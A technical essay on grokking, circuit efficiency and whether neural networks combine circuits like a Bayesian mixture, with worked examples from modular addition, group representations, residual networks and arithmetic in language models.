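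Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. Earlier theorems support this for some kinds of network. Once such a network fits its training data, gradient descent tends to increase the gap between the right logit and the wrong ones relative to the weight norm, even without weight decay. The norm keeps growing because larger logits always reduce the log loss. This preference would explain why grokking still happens without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Confirming it would require measuring each circuit's efficiency in runs without weight decay, because the total norm can rise whether or not gradient descent favours efficient circuits.

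Singh and colleagues make the strongest claim against the efficiency account, saying their experiments refute the link between grokking and weight decay. Their networks grokked without weight decay and while their weight norms were rising. But most of this evidence comes from distillation, in which a new network learns to match the output probabilities of one that has already grokked a related task. Without distillation or weight decay, their networks didn't grok within 15,000 steps when trained on 30% of the data. Distillation gives the new network information about the generalising solution, so distillation may succeed for reasons that have little to do with ordinary grokking.

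They also use "critical data size" differently, setting it at 25% of the data because they saw no grokking from scratch below that within 30,000 steps. But a network that Varma and colleagues trained on only 12% of the data reached full accuracy after 18 million steps. The 25% figure therefore depends on how long the network is trained, and doesn't show where the two circuits become equally efficient.

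Weight decay may also help a network keep a generalising solution. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay grokked as its norm rose, but its test accuracy later collapsed. With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy stayed high.

Results from a few runs can mislead because random starts affect efficiency so much. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a 12,000-parameter network, reports that repeated runs refuted three explanations that single runs had suggested. The efficiency account has better support than those explanations, mainly from ungrokking, but only for tasks in which one circuit can answer every question. A language model needs separate circuits for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and none of them could fit the training data alone. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is harder to define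 in such cases, because the concept applies to circuits that each produce the right answers.

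## Modular addition and group multiplication as a test case

Hänni proposed the circuit account with networks that multiply group elements in mind. Modular addition is the simplest task of this kind, and researchers have almost completely reverse-engineered networks that learn it. In one small network, they can list the candidate circuits, track how training selects among them, and calculate how the circuits' outputs add up.

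### Adding numbers on a circle

With a modulus of $p = 23$, the numbers 0 to 22 sit at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and 15 + 12 gives 4, because 27 is one full turn and 4 more. A network can turn each number $t$ into the angle $2\pi t/p$ and add the angles. It can also use the angle $2\pi kt/p$, so that the numbers go round the circle $k$ times, where $k$ is the frequency. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give the same circle in opposite directions, so there are 11 different frequencies for $p = 23$.

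To add $x$ and $y$ at frequency $k$, the network gives every possible answer $j$ the score

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(x+y-j)}{p}\right).$$

The right answer scores 1. At frequency 1, the answers on either side of it score 0.963. At frequency 5, those two score only 0.20, and the answers nine places above and below the right one score 0.963.

Each frequency alone therefore ranks the right answer first, but only by 0.037. Adding frequencies widens the margin because the highest-scoring wrong answer differs between frequencies. With frequencies 1 and 5 together, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong one 1.17. With all 11, the right answer scores 11 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. For any wrong answer, the 23 angles for $k=0$ to 22 are evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. The cosine for $k=0$ is 1, and the other 22 form equal pairs, one pair for each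 frequency, so the cosines for the 11 frequencies add up to −0.5.

A Bayesian mixture of the same 11 frequencies would do much worse than adding their logits. If we treat each frequency's scores as its logits, a single frequency gives the right answer a probability of 9.3%, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A mixture averages the probabilities, so it also gives 9.3%, whatever the weights. Adding the logits gives 99.98%. A single frequency is an inefficient circuit because it would need logits about 310 times as large to get the same margin over the highest-scoring wrong answers.

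### What one neuron contributes

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron has an incoming weight for every number and an outgoing weight for every answer. It adds its incoming weights for $x$ and $y$, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by each outgoing weight to get its contribution to that answer's logit. In most experiments, the researchers trained on all 529 pairs of numbers, which made training more stable but left no unseen pairs to generalise to.

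After training, each neuron's weights followed two cosine waves of the same frequency:

$$\text{incoming weight for } t = \alpha\cos(\omega t+\phi), \qquad \text{outgoing weight for } j = \beta\cos(\omega j+\psi),$$

where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$. The outgoing phase $\psi$ was twice the incoming phase $\phi$, a relation that the researchers call phase alignment. All 11 frequencies appeared somewhere in the network. The neurons that shared a frequency had phases spread evenly around the circle, and the waves had similar sizes in all neurons.

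The mathematical analysis replaces the ReLU with squaring. When He and colleagues made the same replacement in trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100%, as it did when they used the absolute value. Accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, when they removed the non-linearity or used cubing. The solution therefore relies on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike.

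With squaring and aligned phases, a neuron's contribution to answer $j$ is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\,\big[1+\cos(\omega(x+y)+2\phi)\big]\,\cos(\omega j+2\phi).$$

The first two factors don't depend on $j$ and are never negative. A neuron therefore ranks the answers in the same order for every question, and the question affects only the strength of its contribution. A neuron's top-ranked answer is right for about one question in 23, which is chance. But the neuron contributes most when $x+y$ is close to that answer, so a group of neurons with different top-ranked answers can together identify the right one.

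Three neurons with frequency 1 and phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough. Their waves peak at positions 0, 15⅓ and 7⅔ on the circle of 23. For 3 + 8, the factor in square brackets is 0.01, 1.38 and 1.61 respectively, so the two neurons that peak on either side of 11 contribute nearly everything. The weighted waves add up to exactly $1.5\cos(\omega(11-j))$, which peaks at 11. The same three neurons work for every other pair of inputs, because the parts of their outputs that depend on the phases cancel.

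He et al. describe this as majority voting, although the network adds graded scores rather than counting votes. The errors that cancel are those of individual neurons. Together, the neurons at one frequency form the circuit, which already ranks the right answer first. In Hänni's picture, each circuit is slightly better than chance, whereas here single neurons are at chance and complete circuits are always right, though by a small margin.

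### The voting theorem

The factor $\cos^2(\omega(x-y)/2)$ is the same for every neuron in a frequency group, so voting within the group can't remove it. The strength of each frequency therefore depends on $x-y$. With a modulus of 23, the factor ranges from 1, when $x=y$, down to about 0.005. It can't reach zero because 23 is odd.

He and colleagues prove what the complete sum looks like if every frequency has $N$ neurons, the phases in each group are balanced, and all neurons have the same overall strength $a$. The logit for answer $j$ is then

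$$\frac{aN}{2}\left\{-1+\frac p2\,\mathbb 1[j=x+y]+\frac p4\,\mathbb 1[j=2x]+\frac p4\,\mathbb 1[j=2y]\right\},$$

where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8, the expression in braces is 10.5 for the right answer, 11. It is 4.75 for 6 and 16, the doubles of the two inputs, and −1 for the other 20 answers. The paper calls this a flawed indicator function, because a perfect one would single out the right answer alone.

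The squared cosine causes the false peaks. At a frequency where $x$ and $y$ are about half a turn apart, the wave would strongly lower the score of the answer $2x$, but the squared cosine is close to zero there. The negative terms for $2x$ are therefore too small to cancel the positive ones. The right answer still leads by at least $aNp/8$, and the total error in the network's probabilities is at most $p\,e^{-aNp/8}$. With $p=23$ and $aN=5$, this bound is about 0.00001.

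The researchers also built networks by hand, each with 128 neurons of fixed strength, to measure how much the variety of frequencies and phases matters.

| Frequencies in use | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| 11 | less than 0.00000000000001 |

These figures are for evenly spread phases. When the researchers used all 11 frequencies but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from guessing. Without balanced phases, individual neurons' biases toward particular answers outweigh the signal.

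### How one frequency takes over a neuron

Any list of 23 numbers can be written as a constant plus waves at the 11 frequencies. A neuron's random starting weights therefore contain every frequency, so all the candidates are present before training begins.

To find out which candidate wins, He and colleagues analysed gradient descent from very small starting weights, again with squaring and the full set of questions. Let $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ be the sizes of the frequency-$k$ waves in a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Let $D_k = 2\phi_k-\psi_k$ measure how far their phases are from alignment. Early in training,

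$$\frac{d\alpha_k}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha_k\beta_k\cos D_k,\qquad \frac{d\beta_k}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha_k^2\cos D_k,\qquad \frac{dD_k}{dt}\approx -p\left(4\beta_k+\frac{\alpha_k^2}{\beta_k}\right)\sin D_k.$$

The third equation pulls the phases into alignment. The first two make a wave grow once its phases are roughly aligned, but a badly misaligned wave shrinks at first. None of the equations involves another frequency or another neuron, so at this stage the competition is a race between waves that don't affect each other.

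Small differences at the start become large because an aligned wave of twice the size grows four times as fast. If two aligned waves have the same ratio between incoming and outgoing weights but start at sizes 1 and 0.9, the smaller will have reached 4.7 when the larger reaches 10. When the larger reaches 100, the smaller will have reached only 8.3, so the ratio between their sizes will have risen from about 1.1 to about 12.

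A Bayesian update would have left the odds at 10 to 9, because all frequencies fit the full set of questions equally well. The equations are also the same for every frequency, so which one dominates depends only on the initial sizes and phases. The paper proves that if all the waves in a neuron start at the same size, the one closest to alignment very probably comes to dominate. In experiments with fully random weights, the dominant frequency typically had both a large initial wave and good alignment.

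The equations hold only while the network's outputs are small, and they are not exact for ReLU or finite steps. With ReLU, training from a single frequency also produced weak waves at multiples of that frequency. The main frequency still dominated, so the approximation seems good enough to explain the single-frequency neurons.

The same analysis explains why a wide network learns every frequency. Since 23 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so each has the same chance of winning in a randomly initialised neuron. If 512 neurons choose independently, each frequency gets about 47 of them, and a given frequency has less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of getting none. With only 20 neurons, one or two frequencies would typically be missing.

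### Competition across the whole network

Other networks keep far fewer frequencies. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), Ding, Guo and colleagues compare frequencies to species that compete for limited resources. Their networks look up a vector for each number in a trainable table, called an embedding, then pass the two vectors through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With strong weight decay, only three to five frequencies remain in the embedding.

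Whether a frequency survives again depends on the starting point. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained each one 50 times, varying the training set and the random initial weights in the other layers. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When they made a frequency much stronger than the rest at the start, it nearly always survived, and when they made one much weaker, it rarely did, so initial strength is a cause of survival.

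Initial strength doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive, however. In one test, the researchers started with two strong frequencies and set all the others close to zero. The strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the others in place of the second strongest. A simple classifier based on initial strength and early growth predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy, but always predicting that a frequency dies could do about as well. With a modulus of 59, there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, that prediction would be right 83 to 90% of the time. The classifier is a substantial improvement only if its test data contained a more even mix of frequencies that survived and frequencies that died.

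The number of initial candidates depends on the size of the embedding. If each number's vector has at least $p$ entries, later layers can almost certainly use a linear map to extract a perfect circle for every frequency from a random embedding. When the researchers froze random embeddings for $p = 59$ and trained only the later layers, the test loss fell sharply once the vectors had more than 59 entries. With trainable embeddings, networks with longer vectors also kept more frequencies.

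Ding and colleagues first tried to describe how the frequencies affect one another with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which model populations of predators and prey with terms for encounters between species. These fitted the measured strengths closely, but had too many adjustable terms and became unstable when used to calculate a whole training run. Linear equations, in which each frequency's growth is a weighted sum of the current strengths, worked well. In the fitted equations, some pairs of frequencies increased each other's growth and others reduced it.

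This differs from the independent race inside He's neurons, possibly because all the neurons in Ding's networks read from the same embedding. If weight decay removes a frequency from that embedding, the whole network loses it. In He's networks, each neuron has its own incoming weights and can keep its own frequency. The architectures and training settings also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

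Ding and colleagues also tested how many frequencies a network needs. When they isolated one frequency, the network couldn't do the task. With two, the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. A single perfect frequency would rank the right answer first, but with a modulus of 59 it would do so by a margin of only 0.006, so the network would need either very precise or very large outputs to use that margin.

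### Grokking in three stages

The same frequencies explain how a network moves from memorising to generalising. To study this, He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the addition problems modulo 23, with strong weight decay, and tracked the frequencies in each neuron during training.

The first stage, memorisation, lasted about 2,200 steps. The network learned questions such as 3 + 8 earlier when 8 + 3 was also in the training set. Its accuracy on training questions without such a partner fell to zero before it learned those too. By the end of the stage, it answered all the training questions and about 70% of the test questions correctly. The test accuracy came from memorisation rather than generalisation, because the architecture treats 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 as the same question. About three-quarters of the test questions had their partner in the training set, and accuracy on the rest was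 zero.

By then, each neuron had already begun to develop a main frequency, mixed with smaller waves at other frequencies that helped the network fit the training set. In the second stage, up to about step 10,000, the training loss kept the main waves growing while weight decay removed the others, and test loss fell sharply. After that, the training loss was so small that weight decay dominated. The weights shrank while test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

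Varma and colleagues modelled memorisation and generalisation as separate, competing circuits whose logits are summed. The results from He's networks complicate this picture, because the same neurons hold both the memorised information and the general solution, and the cleanup takes place at the level of waves. An investigator who looked for separate memorising neurons might not find any.

### From addition to groups

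A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a clock hand. The order of the operations doesn't matter in the group of addition modulo 23, but it does in some others, such as the six ways of rearranging three cards. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. If the three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which is a 2-by-2 matrix. No line through the centre stays in place under all six operations, so the matrices can't be split into smaller ones, and the representation is called irreducible. The 3-by-3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates also form a representation,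 but they leave the direction (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so they split into a one-dimensional part and the triangle representation.

The rearrangements of three cards have two other irreducible representations, both of size 1. One assigns 1 to every rearrangement. The other, the sign, assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The squares of the sizes always add up to the number of elements in the group (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*), which here gives $1+1+4=6$. For addition modulo 23, the frequencies are also irreducible representations, and their matrices are rotations of the circle.

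Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalise the circle algorithm to every finite group. The network turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ and multiplies them in its hidden layer. It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For a circle, this score is twice the cosine in the earlier formula.

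The main example is a network that combines rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120. The standard representation, the five-object version of the triangle, uses 4-by-4 matrices. Its score is the number of objects that $c$ puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and the ten answers one swap away from it score 2. The sign representation gives 1 to the 60 answers with the same sign as the right answer and −1 to the other 60. In an equal sum of the two, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong ones score 2, so the margin rises from 2 to 3.

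The trained network used only the sign and standard representations. Chughtai and colleagues found that the corresponding scores explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits, and that keeping only this part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. The network learned the sign representation after about 250 passes through the data and the standard representation after about 50,000.

The sign circuit matches Hänni's description much better than a frequency does. It only narrows 120 possible answers to 60, so it is useful but far from sufficient. The standard circuit isn't weak in this way, since it can pick out the right answer by itself.

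### Different seeds, different representations

When Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with different random seeds, architectures and groups, they consistently found the same algorithm. But the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. These results support what the researchers call weak universality, in which networks follow the same general principles, but count against strong universality, in which they learn the same circuits.

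For some architectures, a theorem explains why irreducible representations appear. Levine describes a result by Marchetti and colleagues about networks whose output stays the same when a group operation shifts their input. If the network's function also determines its weights up to a change of basis in each neuron, then each neuron's weights must form an irreducible representation, up to a fixed linear map. The symmetry of the task then determines which circuits are possible, but not which of them training produces.

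Researchers disagreed for a time about how the group networks work. Stander and colleagues studied the same task as Chughtai and concluded that the networks instead use cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger group that contains it. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure both accounts had missed. For rearrangements of five objects, the neurons of a standard circuit are built from five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The representation's matrices rearrange these vectors, just as the rearrangements of three cards swap the corners of the triangle.

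The circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and its score for answer $z$ to the question $x$ times $y$ is

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big],$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. For the right answer, $\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})$ is the identity, so each pair subtracts an amount proportional to $b^\top b'$. This product is largest when $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector, but the ReLU factor is then zero. The right answer therefore escapes the largest deductions, while a wrong answer can move them to pairs where the factor is positive. For some representations, the paper proves that the right answer always scores highest. The sign circuit is much cheaper and needs only two neurons and a bias.

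Wu and colleagues also tested whether this explanation describes the actual weights. They wrote a program that constructs an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. The program then calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must give the correct answer. For the group of permutations of five objects, the program runs three times as fast as checking all 14,400 questions, and it guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The earlier explanations on their own gave no useful guarantee.

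This is unusually strong evidence for Hänni's requirement that the weights themselves contain a sum of simple computations. The evidence is less certain for the other 55% of networks. Their bounds may be low because the method of calculating them is too conservative, or because the networks do something the explanation leaves out.

### Sampling from a posterior

In modular addition with a prime modulus, the frequencies have equal prior weight by symmetry. If they also fit the data equally well, their posterior weights are equal too. A mixture would then use them all equally, while a sampler would draw some of them at random. Each neuron in He's network in effect draws one frequency, and the number of neurons at a frequency acts as its weight. With 512 neurons, the draws cover all 11 frequencies fairly evenly, so the network weights them much as the mixture would. In a network that keeps only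 three to five frequencies, the random draw still affects which ones the trained network uses.

The resemblance to sampling has a weakness, since drawing from the prior would give the same result. When every candidate fits equally well, the experiment can't show whether training would favour a better one. The labels do align the phases of each wave, which a frequency needs in order to help the network add. But they don't favour one frequency over another, and under the growth equations, whichever had the better start grows stronger.

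Modular addition with a prime modulus can't test for a preference for simplicity, because relabelling the numbers turns one frequency into another and none is simpler than the rest. Other groups are more informative. The irreducible representations of the group of permutations of five objects range in dimension from 1 to 6, and a circuit that uses the sign representation needs two neurons, while a standard circuit needs at least 25. A prior based on parameter volume would presumably favour the sign circuit if both fitted equally well, but the sign alone can't determine the answer, so a comparison has to account for fit as well as size.

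Levine lists as an open problem how likely a network is to learn each set of irreducible representations of a given group, depending on the network's width and the strength of weight decay. The network has one hidden layer and random Gaussian starting weights. He suggests Chughtai's tables of learned representations as the data that a theorem would have to explain. With a formula for these probabilities, researchers could compare training with a Bayesian posterior circuit by circuit.

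## Evidence of aggregation in larger networks

In networks that learn modular addition, researchers can identify the neurons that contribute to the answer and calculate how their outputs add up. This is much harder in a large image classifier or language model, so the evidence there is less direct. Some experiments test whether a network's parts act as an ensemble, a group of predictors whose outputs are pooled. Others test whether the network's outputs match those of a Bayesian mixture, which can be true even if its parts don't act as an ensemble, and vice versa.

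The first section's three predictors, which always give the next bit a probability of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 of being 1, show why. A network that always weighted them equally would be an ensemble, but it would forecast 0.5 after every sequence and learn nothing from the bits it had seen. Another network could count the 1s and 0s so far and look up its forecast in a table. With the right table, it would match the mixture's forecast after every sequence, including 0.797 after three 1s, without containing any predictors to combine.

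### Deleting layers from residual networks

In a residual network, each module adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) pointed out that a signal can go through each module of a residual network or skip it, so a network with $n$ modules has $2^n$ paths from input to output. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 modules, which gives about 18 quadrillion paths. They trained it on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then deleted modules without retraining.

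Deleting any one module from the residual network had no noticeable effect, except for a modest one when the module was among the few that reduce the image's resolution. A 200-layer residual network gave similar results on ImageNet. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. When Veit and colleagues deleted more modules from a residual network, or shuffled their order, the error rose smoothly. Because ensembles also get worse smoothly as they lose members, Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble and don't depend strongly on each other.

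Deleting ten modules leaves one path in 1,024. The paper's figure of about one in a million looks like an arithmetic slip. The deletion raised the error from about 6% to around 20%, which is more than the slight drop in performance the paper describes. Shorter paths are more likely to survive. A path through 10 modules has about a 10% chance of avoiding all ten deleted ones, while a path through 27, the average length, has a chance of about 1 in 2,800.

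During training, almost all of the gradient came through short paths of 5 to 17 modules, although these make up only 0.45% of all paths. A new network was trained with a random 23 of its modules active in each batch, so that it mostly used paths of this length. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested the idea with a 14-layer network that had ten residual functions side by side in each block. This network had 1.7 million parameters, the same as a 110-layer residual network, and its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the deeper network. So width can replace depth on this task, but a shallow network's success is only weak evidence about how a deep one works. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) kept the ensemble interpretation but described the ensemble as dynamic,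 with an effective capacity that changes mainly through the scaling factors in batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network.

The paths aren't separate predictors, however. With two modules, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big),$$

and the last term splits into one part per path only if $f_2$ is linear, which it isn't. Smooth degradation doesn't require an ensemble either. If each module made a small correction to the work of the earlier ones, losing a few would also do limited damage, and later modules might compensate for some of it. The experiments also don't test whether better paths get more weight, as they would in a Bayesian mixture.

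### Splitting a trained network into voters

Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, split their networks at the last layer, where contributions really do add up. Each network had ten hidden layers of 100 neurons and a single logit for a yes-or-no answer. If neuron $m$ of the last hidden layer outputs $g_m(x)$ and has outgoing weight $W_m$, the logit is $\sum_m W_m g_m(x)$. They divided every outgoing weight among $K$ sub-networks:

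$$W_m = \sum_{k=1}^K \alpha_{m,k}, \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_m \alpha_{m,k}\, g_m(x).$$

The sub-networks $f_k$ add up exactly to the original logit, so together they produce the answer. Giving each one an equal share of every weight would only make $K$ identical copies, so Olson and colleagues set a random half of each sub-network's weights to zero. They also required every sub-network to classify all the training examples correctly and used linear programming to find weights that met these conditions.

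In a simulated task with noisy labels, a network fitted all 400 training points and got 85% of new points right. It could be split into eight sub-networks with accuracies between 79% and 82%, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.6. To see roughly how much averaging can help, suppose that $K$ predictors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that each pair has correlation $\rho$. Their average has variance

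$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

The average of eight predictors with equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.6 has 65% of the variance of a single predictor. For ten predictors with a correlation of 0.25, the figure is about 33%.

Olson and colleagues trained networks on 116 small data sets from fields such as agriculture and credit scoring. The median data set had 601 examples, and the networks had 155 parameters per example on average. Even without regularisation, the networks were only 2.4 percentage points less accurate than random forests, which average many decision trees. For data sets with two classes and at least 500 examples, the researchers took each network that had fitted its training data perfectly, split it into ten sub-networks, and found low correlations between the sub-networks' errors.

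On tic-tac-toe positions, the correlation was about 0.25, and the whole network beat its best sub-network on all 25 random splits of the data. On Australian credit applications, the best sub-network beat the whole network by 6% on average. But the researchers used the test results to pick the best of the ten sub-networks, so this doesn't prove that aggregation did harm.

The decomposition shows that the last layer is redundant, but not that training produced these particular sub-networks. They came from a linear program solved after training, and a different random choice of zeros would give different ones. The sub-networks also share all the earlier layers. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that requiring every sub-network to fit the training data perfectly would work very badly on some data sets.

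### Partial heuristics in arithmetic

Research on arithmetic in language models starts from what individual neurons do, so the parts it identifies are better candidates for circuits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, describes arithmetic in these models as a "bag of heuristics", in which no single neuron does the whole calculation. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, favours answers such as 5, 05 and 005.

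*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises the causal evidence from this research. Removing the arithmetic neurons badly damages a model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities comparatively intact. The preserved abilities matter because a deletion that damaged everything would reveal little about arithmetic.

Deletion tests whether neurons are necessary. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also tests whether a small group is nearly sufficient, using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers kept 28 neurons in the feedforward part of layer 18 and set the rest of that part to zero. Accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%. The remaining errors involved larger numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons. All but one of the neurons that the model used for calculations with months, weekdays and hours were among the 28. Because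 the other layers stayed intact, the 28 neurons account only for layer 18's contribution to the calculation.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 8B, and tests them by intervening on one circuit at a time. One neuron in the units circuit responds when the second number ends in 2, and another when the result ends in 6. Addition and subtraction mostly rely on different neurons. Among the 50 most informative neurons for the tens digit in each of layers 15 to 17, the overlap between the two operations was at most 8%.

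Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes parallel paths for addition in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path approximates the sum, while another works out its last digit. The researchers found these paths using attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps between a prompt and the model's response. The graphs only generate hypotheses about the mechanism, so the researchers test these hypotheses by perturbing the model's internal features and observing the effects.

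As with the frequencies in modular addition, adding the paths' logits works much better than mixing their probabilities. Suppose the rough path narrows the sum of two two-digit numbers to between 90 and 99, and the other path determines that it ends in 5. If each path spreads its probability evenly, the first gives 95 a probability of 10% and the second gives it 5%, because 20 numbers from 0 to 198 end in 5. An equal mixture would give 95 a probability of 7.5%, while adding the logits leaves it as the only possible answer.

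A model may also use different circuits for different versions of one task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) examines addition in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The two numbers being added each had one to eight digits, giving 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun disrupted the model's roughly 79,000 internal connections to measure how much the answers depended on each one.

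The results formed about five families, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums with a longer first number, though all the combinations shared some components. Swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so the model doesn't apply one rule for addition consistently. A Bayesian mixture also changes its weights, but according to how well each hypothesis has predicted the data rather than how long the numbers are.

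### An aggregate without voters

A single network can give the same answer as an ensemble without containing one. In *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, Bernstein (2023) considers three ways to classify an input using all the very wide networks that fit a training set: choosing one at random, taking a majority vote, or averaging their outputs and using the sign. Bernstein uses an older term, "Bayes point machine", for a single classifier that approximates their combined answer.

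His argument concerns ReLU networks of infinite width, whose random outputs follow a Gaussian process with kernel $K$. Multiplying all the weights of an $L$-layer network by $\sigma$ multiplies its output by $\sigma^L$. Now keep only the networks that output exactly $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$ on the training inputs $X$, according to their labels $Y$ of +1 or −1. On a new input $x$, the outputs of these networks have

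$$\text{mean } \gamma\,K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{standard deviation } \sigma^L s(x),$$

where $s(x)$ doesn't depend on $\gamma$ or $\sigma$. After division by $\gamma$, the mean is fixed and the spread is proportional to $\sigma^L/\gamma$. As the margin $\gamma$ grows relative to the weights, every network therefore approaches the average of them all. In a seven-layer network, halving the scale of the weights reduces the spread by a factor of 128.

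Bernstein tested finite networks with seven layers and a width of 1,000 on a binary version of MNIST. One network trained to a large margin was about as accurate as a majority vote of 501 networks trained to small margins, and both were substantially more accurate than one small-margin network. A network might therefore match the accuracy of a majority vote because it has a large margin, without combining multiple predictors internally.

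The theory behind this is weaker than the experiment. Under its assumptions, it guarantees only that the averaged classifier makes at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as many errors as a random member of the ensemble, so it can't prove that averaging helps. It also assumes a fixed kernel, as in the lazy regime, so it doesn't cover ensembles of networks that learn new features.

### Networks trained on a known mixture

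Testing whether a network's outputs match a Bayesian mixture is easier on data for which the mixture can be calculated exactly. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, made such data by repeatedly drawing a random source and generating a sequence from it. The networks learned to predict each next symbol in a sequence without a label identifying its source.

If source $\tau$ has probability $p(\tau)$, the sequences follow the distribution $\xi(x) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,p(x\mid\tau)$, which is a Bayesian mixture. No predictor has a lower expected log loss than $\xi$. A predictor $\pi$ loses on average an extra

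$$\sum_x \xi(x)\,\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

bits per sequence, and this is zero only if $\pi$ and $\xi$ agree on every sequence that can occur. Training therefore pushes a network towards the mixture's predictions, whatever computation it uses to produce them. It also means that a network whose average loss is very close to the mixture's must make nearly the same predictions, and not merely equally good ones.

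One set of experiments used variable-order Markov sources, in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. For example, the probability of a 1 might be 0.9 after a 1, 0.2 after 00 and 0.6 after 10. These strings of earlier bits, called contexts, form a tree. An algorithm called context tree weighting calculates the exact mixture over all trees up to a chosen depth, in this case 24.

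Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five architectures in three sizes, including Transformers and LSTMs. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, each 256 bits long. On new sequences of that length, larger networks did better in every architecture, and the largest Transformers and LSTMs matched the optimal mixture. Plain recurrent networks and those with an added memory tape did worst. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs did best and the Transformers failed.

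The researchers also trained networks on the output of random programs in a simple universal language. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 output symbols. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so they compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss. To calculate the bound, they removed redundant instructions from the program that generated each output and used the prior probability of the shortened program. Larger networks again did better, and all the architectures had a loss below the bound.

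Beating the bound is not trivial, because the networks are not given the programs. But the bound is loose because it counts only one program per output, and the true loss of Solomonoff induction could be much lower. The experiment shows that larger networks predict program outputs better, but it does not show how close they come to the optimal mixture.

Training on these outputs also helped Transformers a little on 15 other algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The researchers changed the sampling distribution to produce more interesting programs, which raised the yield by a factor of 137. They proved that the new distribution still gives a Solomonoff prior, but for a different universal machine. This fits Sterkenburg's objection that the choice of machine leaves a lot of freedom in what the prior favours.

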